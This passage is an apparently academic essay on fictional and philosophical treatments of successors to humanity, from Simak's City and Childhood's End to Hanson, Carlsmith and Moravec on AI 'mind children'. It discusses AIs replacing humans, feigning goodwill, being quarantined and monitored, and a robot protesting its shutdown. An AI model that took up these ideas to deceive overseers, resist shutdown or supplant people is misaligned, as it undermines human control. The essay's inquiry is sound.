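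Most of the humans leave voluntarily. Sýkora (2021), in *Post-dog tales about human extinction*, considers "Desertion", the tale that explains their departure, so central that the book should have taken its title. Explorers on Jupiter have a machine that turns them into Lopers, the planet's most intelligent animals, but nobody who goes out in this form comes back. Fowler, one of the scientists, tries it with his old dog, Towser, and finds a Loper's life so much richer that neither can bear to return. After five years, Fowler goes back to tell everyone, but he can't put the experience into words. Then a mutant called Joe completes an unfinished Martian philosophy that lets people grasp another person's point of view from the inside. Once they can share Fowler's experience, most of humanity leaves for Jupiter.

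Vaccari objected that an unknown good can't give us a reason to become posthuman. Simak avoids this objection by inventing a way for people to experience the good before choosing it. People who had felt what Fowler felt would be making a very well-informed choice, even though Joe, who makes this possible, is only amusing himself and doesn't care what happens to them.

Simak deliberately made the dogs in *City* gentle. Silverberg's *Introduction to Clifford Simak's City* quotes him as saying that he wrote the series in revulsion against mass killing and made the dogs and robots "the kind of people I would like to live with". He added that they had to be dogs or robots because people weren't like that. Silverberg, a science fiction writer who knew Simak and thought him a thoroughly kind man, calls the book an excursion into misanthropy.

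But *"Aesop" and the Ambiguity of Clifford Simak's City* (Ower, 1979) points out that the dogs' society has serious problems. The dogs forbid animals to kill one another, and they need wardens and spies to enforce the ban. Wolves still kill in secret, and the animals that no longer die from violence or disease become too numerous. Peter, a boy who is one of the few remaining humans, reinvents the bow and shoots a robin, then bravely faces a predator from another world that the dogs can't deal with. Jenkins, a seven-thousand-year-old robot, admires his courage but still exiles the humans from Earth to protect the dogs' way of life.

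Intelligent ants later overrun the planet. Poison would stop them, but the dogs don't know chemistry, and their principles would forbid poisoning the ants anyway, so they lose the Earth. Dietrich, who wanted to leave the planet to "nice machines", would need to explain what those machines should do about a threat like this.

Steven Spielberg's film *A.I. Artificial Intelligence* (2001) is about David, a robot boy built to love his adoptive mother. She abandons him, and he is trapped under the sea, then under ice, for two thousand years. By the time slender, graceful beings dig him out, humans are extinct. No Film School's *The Meaning of the Ending of Steven Spielberg's 'A.I. Artificial Intelligence'* describes these beings as robots that kept advancing after humans died out, though some viewers have taken them for aliens, and Senses of Cinema's *A.I. Artificial Intelligence* allows for either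 reading. The beings treasure David because he knew living people. They use a strand of his mother's hair to make a copy of her who can live for only one day, which is the happiest day of his life.

Stanley Kubrick, who developed *A.I. Artificial Intelligence* for years before Steven Spielberg took it over, wanted the film to be "sentimental, dreamlike—a fable", according to The Ringer's *From Kubrick to Spielberg* (2021). SlashFilm's *Steven Spielberg's Divisive Ending For A.I. Artificial Intelligence Was Stanley Kubrick's Original* reports that Brian Aldiss, who wrote the original short story, found the ending "overly sympathetic". Spielberg replied that Kubrick had planned it.

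The ending is more disturbing than either description suggests, because nobody asks the mother. The successors create her as a present for the robot David and leave her husband and her other son out of her only day. David's makers had treated him in much the same way when they built him as a child to comfort grieving parents. In the successors' defence, the woman enjoys her day and would otherwise have had none. Even so, they treat the one human they make as a toy, despite their reverence for humanity.

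### Children who surpass us

In Arthur C. Clarke's *Childhood's End* (1953), aliens called the Overlords take control of Earth. They end war, poverty and cruelty to animals, and they forbid space travel. After decades of this golden age, human children develop enormous mental powers and lose interest in their parents. The Overlords then reveal that they came to prepare humanity for the Overmind, a vast collective intelligence that the children will join. The children's faces become "emptier than the faces of the dead", and they use up the Earth as they leave. Jan Rodricks, the last man, stays behind to describe the end to the departing Overlords.

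In *The Overlord's Burden*, Candelaria reads the Overlords as idealised British colonial officials. They speak perfect English, govern through the existing United Nations, and are fond of their favourite human the way a man is fond of an intelligent dog. They hide their appearance for fifty years, until nobody is likely to rebel on discovering that they look like devils. When opponents kidnap the head of the United Nations, they can't answer his challenge to name one thing the Overlords have done that wasn't ultimately beneficial.

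Candelaria argues that Clarke wants us to side with the Overlords here. But even the people who were grateful for the Overlords' rule had not consented to its purpose, because nobody had told them what it was.

The successors in *Childhood's End* are our own children, but they have no use for anything we have made or learned. A scientist who hoped that later generations would continue her work would find none of it in the Overmind, the collective mind they join. Huntington (1974), in *The Unity of Childhood's End*, nevertheless sees the destruction of the Earth as a continuation of the human spirit, because the Overmind expresses something that was always potentially in us. He also observes that humanity receives this state as a kind of grace, not through its own efforts.

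Readers disagree about whether the ending is happy. *Wow! Wait, What?* (2012) describes a wife who has always found it horrifying and a husband who has thought it happy since he was twelve. They agree about everything that happens in the book, so their disagreement must be about what is valuable.

Clarke's own view is hard to establish. According to a review on Slashdot, the first edition carried a note saying that the opinions in the book were not the author's. The critic David Samuelson (1973), in an essay also called *Childhood's End*, suggested that Clarke may have realised how indefensible it would seem to give up reason and individuality for union with the Overmind. *Immortal Man and Mortal Overlord* objects that this explanation assumes Clarke meant the Overmind to be God and the Overlords to be devils. A simpler possibility is that Clarke, who chaired the British Interplanetary Society,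 didn't want people to think he agreed with the Overlords that "the stars are not for Man".

Tisdall (2016) places Clarke's novel among several British books of the 1950s about extraordinary children. In one of them, John Wyndham's *The Midwich Cuckoos* (1957), children with a shared mind and the power to control adults grow up in an English village, until a man they trust kills them and himself with a bomb. Clarke's children do far more damage, but his adults mostly accept their fate, probably in part because the Overlords, who have been right about everything else, tell them the change is an advance.

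Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot", portrays a much more violent succession. The robots are workers of artificial flesh who rise up and kill everyone except Alquist, a builder who works with his hands as they do. But they wear out after a few decades, and someone has burned the only instructions for making more. They beg Alquist to rediscover the secret, and he can't. In the last act, he hears two young robots, Primus and Helena, laughing together. He tests them by threatening to dissect one, and each offers to die in the other's place. Alquist sends them out into the world as a new Adam and Eve, and thanks God that life will not perish.

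Alquist's blessing of the robot couple at the end of Karel Čapek's *R.U.R.* doesn't excuse the robots' slaughter of humanity. He can think the killing monstrous and still be glad that somebody is left. Audiences tend to share his relief because each of the two robots is willing to die for the other. They may not notice that Čapek never establishes that the couple can have children. If the couple can't, Alquist has gained companions, but the robots will die out too.

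### Rescuers who change us

Octavia Butler's Xenogenesis novels (1987–1989) begin after a nuclear war, when aliens called the Oankali have rescued the survivors. One survivor, Lilith, wakes aboard their ship and learns that they have cured her of cancer without asking. The Oankali live by exchanging genes with the species they meet, and they want children who are part human and part Oankali. They believe that humans will destroy themselves again because they are both intelligent and hierarchical, so they sterilise everyone who refuses to join them. The resisters can live long, healthy lives, but they can't have human children. This is close to what Panickssery's llamas do to the chimpanzees, except that the Oankali first saved their victims' lives.

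The Oankali can sense what is happening in a human body and often trust this more than what the person says. One of them makes Lilith pregnant and tells her that she was ready for a child but could never have said so. Even if it is right about what she wanted, wanting a child doesn't amount to consent. A woman on hunger strike has still decided to refuse food, even though she wants it badly and her doctors can measure how badly.

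In the second novel, Lilith's partly Oankali son Akin persuades his elders to let the resisters settle Mars and have human children there. Most of the Oankali think this is cruel because they expect the colony to end in another war. If they are right, the resisters' descendants will suffer terribly for the freedom Akin won, and a critic could say he should not have argued for the colony. But the Oankali have seen only one human catastrophe, and they have a motive to believe their theory of human nature, since it implies that all humans should have the part-Oankali children the Oankali want.

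Butler also shifts the point of view from Lilith in the first novel to Jodahs, another of her children, who narrates the third and is not quite human or Oankali. By then, the human resisters seem like strangers to a reader who has come to feel at home with the mixed family.

In Adrian Tchaikovsky's *Children of Time* (2015), scientists mean to release monkeys on a distant planet along with a virus that will make them intelligent, but the monkeys die on the way and the virus works on jumping spiders instead. Over thousands of years, the spiders develop cities, religion and science. The last humans then arrive in a worn-out ship from a ruined Earth and try to take the planet. The spiders could kill them all, but instead they board the ship and infect the crew with a version of the virus that makes its carriers recognise one another as kin. The fighting stops, and later generations of humans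 and spiders explore space together.

In effect, the spiders carry out the plan of Williams's well-meaning aliens to rid us painlessly of our prejudices. They have a good excuse, since the humans were about to wipe them out. Unlike the drug in Scheffler's infertile world, which made people believe something false, the virus gives people an attitude they ought to have had already, because the spiders really are intelligent, loyal and curious. Still, a human who later wondered whether she was right to love her spider neighbours could not treat her love as evidence, because the virus would have produced it whatever the spiders were like. Tchaikovsky tells about half the story from the spiders' side, so by the end his readers care about them without being infected.

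In Yudkowsky's story *Three Worlds Collide* (2009), a human starship meets two alien species. The Babyeaters eat most of their children, who are conscious and terrified, and they regard this as the heart of morality. The Super Happy People live in almost constant pleasure and can't tolerate suffering in anyone. The humans want to stop the Babyeaters by force. But the Super Happy People, who are much more powerful, feel the same way about humans, because humans allow their children to feel pain. The Super Happy People propose a compromise in which all three species change. Humans would give up pain and embarrassment, among other things, and everyone would adopt a harmless version of baby-eating, limited to infants who aren't yet conscious.

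The humans can't simply object that nobody may change a species without its consent, because they planned to do that to the Babyeaters. They could say that the Babyeaters have victims, whereas a child who grazes her knee will grow up to be glad that she could feel things. The Super Happy People could answer that humans who had lost the capacity for pain would be glad of that too. Being glad afterwards can't settle the matter, because the treatment itself would make people glad.

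Yudkowsky wrote a "normal" ending, in which humanity gives in, and a "true" ending, in which the humans blow up a star to cut off the route to their other worlds, killing billions of their own people so that the rest can stay as they are. The labels suggest that he prefers the second, but some readers may wonder whether the freedom to feel grief and embarrassment is worth billions of lives. Such a choice would be easier if people could sample the new life first, as they can in *City*.

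### The end without heirs

In Mary Shelley's *The Last Man* (1826), humanity has no successors. A plague in the late twenty-first century kills everyone except, apparently, an Englishman called Lionel Verney, while other animals go on as before. Alone in Rome, he writes a history of the catastrophe and dedicates it to the dead, but then imagines that a couple may have survived somewhere and that their children might read it. He finally sails away with a dog and some books, including Homer and Shakespeare, to look for other people.

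Scheffler's historian lost heart when he learned that humanity would soon end. Verney's example suggests that writing history in such a world is possible, but hard without imagining a reader. Shelley had to explain how her own readers came to have Verney's book, so in her introduction she pretends to have pieced it together from prophetic writings she found in a cave near Naples in 1818. Stapledon also sends his last human's story into the past, where there are still people to read it.

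The two books end in very different moods. Verney is desolate, but the youngest of the Last Men says that "it is very good to have been man". The seeds explain little of this difference, because the Last Men have almost no hope that any will grow. Their main consolation is the belief that nothing can undo what humanity has been. Verney could have believed that too, although he would still have been lonely.

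### What can stories show?

The works differ in how they tell the story, what the humans have agreed to, and what the author simply decides:

| Work | Who tells it | Do the humans agree? | What remains of humanity | What the author decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Last and First Men* | One of the Last Men | Nobody asks those who lose their place | Past minds that the Last Men study, and a tendency in the seeds | Remote descendants would still love us |
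| *City* | Dogs | Most do, but Jenkins exiles others | Stories that the dogs doubt | Talking dogs would be gentle |
| *A.I.* | A narrator who sounds like one of the successors | The film doesn't show how humans died out | David's memories | Machines would revere the species that made them |
| *Childhood's End* | An outside narrator | Only to the Overlords' rule | Descent, and perhaps a spirit | Joining the Overmind is an advance |
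| *R.U.R.* | The characters on stage | No | The capacity for love | Two robots really are in love |
| Xenogenesis | Lilith's point of view, then her children's | Some do, with few alternatives | Genes and memories, and a colony on Mars | The Oankali mean well |
| *Children of Time* | Humans and spiders in turn | No | The humans themselves, with a new sense of kinship | The virus does no other harm |
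| *Three Worlds Collide* | The human side | In one ending, under threat | Humans who can't suffer, or a remnant who still can | The Super Happy People keep their word |

The last column lists what we would most like to know about real successors, but an author can simply stipulate each item. Some authors have acknowledged this. Stapledon called his book an attempt at myth, thought prophecy futile, and made our species destroy itself "for aesthetic purposes". Simak described *City* as a kind of wish fulfilment. The critic Huntington similarly says that when we start reading, we accept Clarke's idea of progress as part of the novel's reality, whether or not we would accept it as an account of the actual world.

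Stories are better evidence about our own attitudes. Readers and audiences readily accept successors who make sacrifices for one another, remember us fondly and seem to have feelings, even if they are dogs, spiders or robots. That counts against the idea that people care only about the survival of *Homo sapiens*. But some of this acceptance is due to how the stories are told. Human actors play David, Primus and Helena, as well as Data in the *Star Trek* episode that opens Danaher's paper, and Tchaikovsky gives his spiders thoughts in fluent English. Successors who behaved the same way but looked like grey boxes and never spoke would be harder to love.

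The stories also provide cases that a theory of successors should explain. Someone who thinks only well-being matters has to say what, if anything, is wrong with the Oankali, and someone who thinks consent is essential has to say whether the spiders should have let themselves be exterminated. We can also change one detail of a story at a time. If the machines in *A.I.* turned out to feel nothing, their kindness would be just as useful to David, but many viewers would find the ending much bleaker.

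A novel can test an idea more thoroughly than a philosopher's short example, because the novelist has to work out what happens next. A philosopher can just say that the successors never harm anyone, but Simak had to consider who would enforce that rule, what the wolves would do, and how such gentle creatures would cope with an enemy. His answers are invented, but they show that the idea is more complicated than it looks.

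Fictional portrayals of kind successors don't make real successors more likely to be kind. A detailed story can seem more probable than a vague one, although every detail gives it another chance to be wrong. Suppose successors had an 80% chance of being conscious, and the same chance of being kind, of caring about us, and of being able to last. If these chances were independent, the chance of all four would be only about 41%. The many stories in which robots murder everyone are no better as evidence, because their plots required a villain.

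## What attitude should we take toward our successors?

People may have to decide how to treat their successors before anyone knows whether the successors will be kind. If aliens or some later species take our place after we are gone, we will have nothing to decide. But successors that we build or bring up will interact with us, and how we treat them may affect what they become. Some writers think we should regard them as our children. Others stress what any maker owes to a creature that can suffer, or advise the caution we would show towards powerful new neighbours. A person could hold all these attitudes at once, but they have conflicting implications for how much control we should keep.

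### Children of our minds

Moravec meant it seriously when he called intelligent machines our progeny. In *The Universal Robot* (1991), he argued that humans have two kinds of heredity, one carried by DNA and the other passed on culturally through example, language, books and lately machines. He thought that the cultural part already contained far more information, and that a fully intelligent robot would mark the point at which culture could continue without biology. Such robots would learn our skills and share our goals, so he called them "the children of our minds". By the time he wrote *Robot* (1999), he expected machines to surpass us by 2050 and was content with that, since parents want their children to outdo them.

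A father can be delighted when his daughter becomes a better surgeon than he was, but he would be less delighted if she then moved into his house and forced him out. In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec himself wrote of a human race "usurped by its own artificial progeny".

The economist Robin Hanson, who once worked in AI research, thinks we are mistaking our descendants for invaders. One can reconstruct his argument from Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023) and his blog post *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*:

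1. Natural selection favours creatures that are wary of the rivals living alongside them, even similar ones, and that indulge their descendants, even very different ones.
2. In the general theory of Darwinian selection, a thing's descendants are the later things that it causes to share its tendencies. DNA is only one way of doing this, and human evolution has long been mostly cultural.
3. Advanced AIs are inheriting our culture, including laughter, friendship, art and law, and will pass it on to the AIs they help to build.
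4. So future AIs are literally our descendants, and anyone whose instincts tell her to fight them because they are strange is making "a huge evolutionary mistake".

Hanson compares people who would stop AI to someone who would keep everyone on Earth for fear that settlers in space, with so much more room to grow, would eventually dominate us. Before there are any settlers, he says, we have no evolutionary reason to prefer one kind of descendant to another. But he allows an exception for people who expect their own descendants to be badly suited to space. Most parents could claim a similar exception for AI, because their children will be human and will have to compete with the machines.

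Hanson defines descendants so broadly that yours include a novel you write, a computer virus you release, and pebbles that roll the same way as one you kicked into them. He accepts this, and says that the descendants most worth indulging are those that inherit more of our features, most need our support, do least harm to our other descendants and seem likely to spread widely. So it matters less than he suggests whether AIs count as descendants. A woman who fears that AIs will kill her children can agree that they are descendants and still say that they would do too much harm to deserve indulgence.

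An evolutionary mistake need not be a mistake of any other kind. Natural selection favours whatever spreads, so by that standard a couple who use contraception make a serious mistake and a langur that kills his predecessor's infants does not. Nobody thinks the couple should follow the langur's example. Hanson is more persuasive if he only means to explain away a fear that evolved in response to rival tribes. But a fear that comes entirely from evolution can still be justified, as a fear of snakes is when it stops someone from reaching under a log.

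One reader of *Who Are Your "Descendants"?* replied that people rarely care about descendants just because they are descendants. They are attached to particular people they know, and to humanity because of what humans have in common. Suppose a grandmother learns that a hospital swapped two babies eight years ago. She will go on loving the boy she has been walking to school, and may be merely curious about the one who carries her genes. Her love comes from the life they have shared rather than from ancestry. She might therefore also come to love a machine she had helped to raise, but she can't love it yet.

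Until she does, the machine's cultural inheritance gives her a reason to favour it only if she cares about that culture. People who care about a culture usually care about a particular way of life. A Welsh speaker who hopes people will still speak Welsh in 2200 would take little comfort in machines that had read every Welsh book but talked to each other in English.

### What makers owe

Parents have duties to a child whether or not they love it. In *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Garza argue that we would have similar duties to any machines we made that could reason, enjoy themselves and suffer much as humans do. If one being deserves more moral consideration than another, they say, some relevant difference must explain why. They think that only psychological and social differences are relevant, and that some possible machines would not differ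 from us in either way.

Suppose you build such a robot for $1,000 and pay $10 a month to keep it running. After two years, you decide to shut it down and spend the money on a magazine subscription instead. When the robot protests, you reply that it owes you its life and should be thankful for the time it has had. Schwitzgebel and Garza compare you to Ana and Vijay, an imaginary couple who painlessly kill their son on his ninth birthday because they want a boat. The killing is wrong even though he has been happy and they would never have had him if they had known they would have to support him until he was eighteen.

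It would be wrong for anyone to destroy the robot, because it wants to go on living. But you have a special duty to pay its $10 a month that a passer-by doesn't have, because you created it and it depends on you. Schwitzgebel and Garza say that makers must support such a being, or at least send it out into the world with a fair chance of a satisfactory life. On the second option, the duty needn't last forever, and we would no longer owe most of it to successors who could run their own power stations.

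The relationship between a maker and an intelligent machine could be modeled on several others. An employer's duties are usually too weak. A parent's duties fit better when the machine couldn't survive alone and its maker shapes its character as it grows. Someone who ran a simulated world full of conscious minds would be more like a god, able to send disasters, raise the dead and set everybody's usual level of happiness. She would be more responsible for her creatures' suffering than any parent is for a child's. For artificial life in general, Witkowski and Schwitzgebel suggest in *The Ethics of Life as It Could Be* (2024) that some makers' duties may resemble those of an owner to a pet.

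Most people alive when such machines appear won't have built any. Schwitzgebel and Garza argue that those who knowingly or negligently accept policies that harm their society's AIs share responsibility for the harm. That gives ordinary citizens some duty to the machines, but a much weaker one than a parent has to a child.

These duties undermine the most obvious reason to build such machines, which is to have them work for us. If a machine is a person, we may not use it merely as a tool. In *Why Should We Build Artificial People?* (2024), Balistreri asks why we should then make one. We might try to build persons who love to serve. Moravec, in *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (1994), expected few qualms about this. He said it takes force and indoctrination to enslave a human, but engineers can build a robot to enjoy the role, much as evolution produced worker insects and self-sacrificing mothers.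 The philosopher Steve Petersen has also defended contented robot servants.

Balistreri agrees with Mark Walker, who objects that the makers of such a servant would irreversibly rob it of its autonomy. *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom* (2020) argues that AI with a moral claim equal to ours should have self-respect and the freedom to explore values other than those we might impose. Schwitzgebel and Garza especially worry that people will build machines that cheerfully sacrifice themselves for their makers.

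"Rob" is not quite the right word, since the servant never had any autonomy to lose. Moravec's comparison with mothers helps to show what is wrong, because an owner who designs a servant to be devoted to him benefits from that devotion, while evolution gains nothing from a mother's. The servant's contentment is not evidence that the owner treats it fairly, because he also designed it to be content.

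Balistreri considers whether people might instead want machines to love as their children. He suspects that most would prefer a human child, and that a machine that could look after itself from its first day might never become attached to parents who had nothing to teach it. Someone who wants a successor can avoid the dilemma, because a successor doesn't have to work for us. But companies mostly build machines to do work, so our successors might begin as workers whom nobody expected to have lives of their own.

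### Wary neighbours

Hanson thinks that much of the fear of AI is intolerance, like the hostility people often show to foreigners. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*, shares some of his discomfort but points out that some differences are worth fearing. If Bob likes murder, his neighbours have good reason to worry when he gains power. Hanson expects AIs to behave roughly as people do, because they will fill human roles and face legal and social pressures. Carlsmith thinks this needs more argument. A machine that fits into an office needn't share its colleagues' values, and the law may not restrain machines that hold most of the hard power.

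In another essay, Carlsmith discusses two men who tried to befriend wild animals. Craig Foster, a filmmaker, dived every day in a South African kelp forest until a wary octopus reached out and touched his hand. Timothy Treadwell spent thirteen summers among grizzly bears in Alaska, petting and talking to them. He refused to put electric fences around his camp, though they would not have made him any less gentle, and in 2003 a bear killed and ate him and his girlfriend. Carlsmith thinks Treadwell was right to see the bears as fellow creatures, although they didn't see him that way.

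Machines could be harder to judge than bears. Carlsmith expects some to be funny and gracious, and to know us better than our friends do. Their graciousness would be poor evidence of goodwill, because developers train them to seem human and they may have their own reasons to appear fonder of us than they are.

Carlsmith also separates two fears that people tend to lump together. One is that AIs will kill us, steal from us or overthrow our governments. The other is that they will steer the future according to values that make it worthless. If someone attacks us, ordinary morality lets us use force that would otherwise be wrong, but it is much less clear what it lets us do about harmless neighbours with peculiar tastes. Carlsmith imagines a sect of kind, law-abiding people who appeared in the 1960s and mainly want to spend their money making paperclips. A liberal society would leave them alone,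 as it does stamp collectors.

Carlsmith calls our preferences "meddling" when we want other people to use what is properly theirs differently. He thinks privacy doesn't excuse torturing a child at home, or a digital mind on a home computer. But he thinks a human who woke up in a peaceful civilisation of paperclip makers should mostly leave it alone. In his view, we should be "nice" by giving some weight to what others want because they want it. This means not killing or enslaving them, and helping them on their own terms when we can do so with little sacrifice. His standard, like Christiano's golden rule, involves imagining that we have changed places. If aliens found that they were about to create us, they should have no reason to fear us as people fear a paperclip maximiser.

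The paperclip sect is easy to tolerate partly because it is small. If its members never slept or died, and bought nearly everything within a century, their neighbours would have a serious complaint even if every purchase was legal. To divide resources fairly, we also need to know how many people there are. Schwitzgebel and Garza imagine a machine that splits into a million persons on 1 November, all of whom claim unemployment benefit. They vote on 2 November and merge back into one the next day, having collected a million people's benefits and elected their candidate. We would need new rules about who counts as one person before we could live fairly with such a neighbour.

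If nobody knows what a machine intends, quarantine may be a better model than war or tolerance. Officials may confine a traveller who might have a deadly disease, although she has done nothing wrong. But they must give her a decent room, test her as soon as they can, and release her if she is well. Similarly, we could monitor machines that might be persons and limit their power, but we would have to avoid treating them cruelly or keeping them in permanent bondage. Nobody has a reliable test for goodwill, however, so the quarantine might never end, and people who profited from the machines' work would have little incentive to end it.

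### How far may we shape their values?

We could avoid much of this trouble by making minds that wanted what we want from the start. Hanson doubts that we could expect even our human descendants to want what we want. In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, he argues that cultural change has roughly tracked technological and economic change, which may soon become more than fifty times faster. Our human descendants would then have very different values too, possibly while we are still alive. In *AI is Acceleration*, he adds that ancestors have typically made great sacrifices for their descendants even though the descendants' values kept changing, and that ancestors would need unprecedented powers to prevent those changes.

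Carlsmith doesn't see why this should reassure us. We are glad that the ancient Greeks didn't make us more like themselves, but beings who loved suffering would be equally glad that we had let them exist. He thinks a better test is whether the Greeks would be glad if they thought it over. If we could persuade Aristotle that slavery is wrong, then he would have defeated his own deeper aims by fixing our values in advance. But Hanson denies that reflection has much to do with how values change. If our successors' values would still horrify us after we had fully understood them, past changes in values give us no reason to welcome them.

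Choosing who will exist is also different from brainwashing someone. In Carlsmith's example, a boulder is rolling towards a button that will create Sally, who cares only about paperclips. If you divert the boulder to a button that creates Bill, who cares about moral duties, you have done nothing to Sally's mind. Carlsmith warns that current AI training is less like creating a mind from scratch than this case is, so it raises more serious worries about brainwashing.

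People have long shaped later generations by bringing up children and founding states, but neither is quite like designing a mind:

| | Raising a child | Founding a constitution | Designing a mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| What exists beforehand | A temperament that nobody chose | Citizens with aims of their own | Perhaps nothing, or a partly trained system |
| What the shapers control | Some of the child's surroundings, for some years | What governments and citizens may do | What the mind wants, possibly forever |
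| What makes later disagreement possible | Friends, books and growing up | Public argument and amendments | Whatever room the designers leave for it |
| How far a mistake spreads | Usually one family | One country | Every copy of the mind |

Balistreri accepts shaping machines' values through education but not through programming, because an educated person can later criticise and reject what her parents taught her. He suggests letting artificial children grow up gradually, with their makers moving each child's memories into increasingly adult devices. He concludes that we may have to prevent machines from becoming persons if we can't influence their values through education.

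The contrast is less sharp than he makes it, since an upbringing can have permanent effects and engineers might design a mind that was very good at questioning itself. A more important difference is that a child will develop a character even if her parents don't try to form one. A machine's designers can't stand back in the same way, because a mind without any values would have no reason to do anything, and accident or the market would determine whatever the designers didn't choose.

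The founders of a state bind people who never voted for them, but a citizen can obey a law and still detest it. People who detest a law are often the ones who get it changed. Moravec wanted to build laws so deeply into robot companies that they would be "happy to die to ensure their legality". Companies like that might not object even to a bad law.

He didn't expect this control to last. Companies alone in space, far from human voters, would redesign themselves, and the built-in laws would matter less and less. He thought such minds might often change their detailed design but rarely alter a "constitution" of general principles. The principles that worked best would gradually spread. So the founders might influence their successors for a very long time, but they couldn't guarantee anything.

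Carlsmith's distinction between violent neighbours and odd ones suggests that designers should shape some values more firmly than others. Parents do all they can to teach a child not to hit people, and nobody calls it brainwashing, but they would wrong the child if they made him unable to want any career except dentistry. Likewise, designers could try to make a mind's respect for other people's lives and freedom very secure, but let the mind work out for itself what to enjoy and admire. Yudkowsky would want them to secure a dislike of repetition as well. Even his view doesn't require making our present opinions permanent, which would be risky because we could be as wrong about chickens as Aristotle was about slaves.

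### What would they owe us?

Moravec imagined that machines would keep us in comfort. In *The Universal Robot*, the machines move their industry into space and subsidise the Earth as a nature preserve. Three years later, he suggested that governments tax robot companies to pay people pensions, and gradually lower the retirement age towards birth. Elon University quotes an account of his views in which the machines remember us kindly as their creators, even if they eliminate us.

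Hanson is less confident about our retirement in *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*. Older minds might hope to live off their investments, he writes, but this is far from certain if cultures come to change as much in a decade as they now would in a thousand years.

Our successors wouldn't owe us a pension merely because we had made them, just as children don't owe their parents for their existence. A grown daughter may owe her parents something for years of care, but much less if they had her only to work on the farm. Likewise, the gratitude our successors owed us would depend on how we had treated them. Moravec wanted to give humans the vote and keep the machines in "disenfranchised bondage", so his machines would owe us little. Balistreri thinks that a machine would find it easier to feel gratitude if it had grown up slowly under its parents' care.

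Successors would have the same duty not to kill us that strangers have, even if we had treated them badly. But if they reasoned far better than we do, they might think they had found a relevant difference that lowered our moral status. One possible answer, which Schwitzgebel and Garza discuss, is that every being that reasons well enough has full moral status, and greater intelligence doesn't raise it further. A threshold below humans and above pigs is suspiciously convenient for us, though. We could give this answer more credibly if we already took trouble over less intelligent creatures.

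We could also claim a share of the world because we were here first. A family that has lived on an island for generations has a claim to the island, though not to the whole ocean. Likewise, we could claim the Earth, but hardly distant galaxies. Successors who had spread through the solar system would give up very little by leaving us the Earth, since it catches less than a two-billionth of the Sun's light. If they were nice in Carlsmith's sense, they would make that small sacrifice and we would survive. But humans often refuse to make small sacrifices for other animals, so we can't assume that successors would make one for us.

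Moravec offers a selfish reason for our successors to behave well. Beings who live very long and remember everyone they have dealt with will find it easier to trade if they have a reputation for decency. This would protect us only if their trading partners cared how they had treated us. Perhaps their own successors would care. If our successors plan to build minds cleverer than their own, they have reason not to set an example of disposing of their makers.

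Other kinds of successor would have different obligations. If an upload was the same person as before, she would still have to keep the promises she made when she had a body. Aliens who found us alive would owe us what strangers owe one another, even though we had done nothing for them.

If humanity had died out, our successors could still remember us. Those who believe that we can wrong the dead could say that anyone who inherited our culture should at least tell the truth about where it came from. This wouldn't require the devotion to the past shown by Stapledon's Last Men. An honest history would include our cruelty to farmed chickens as well as achievements like our cathedrals.
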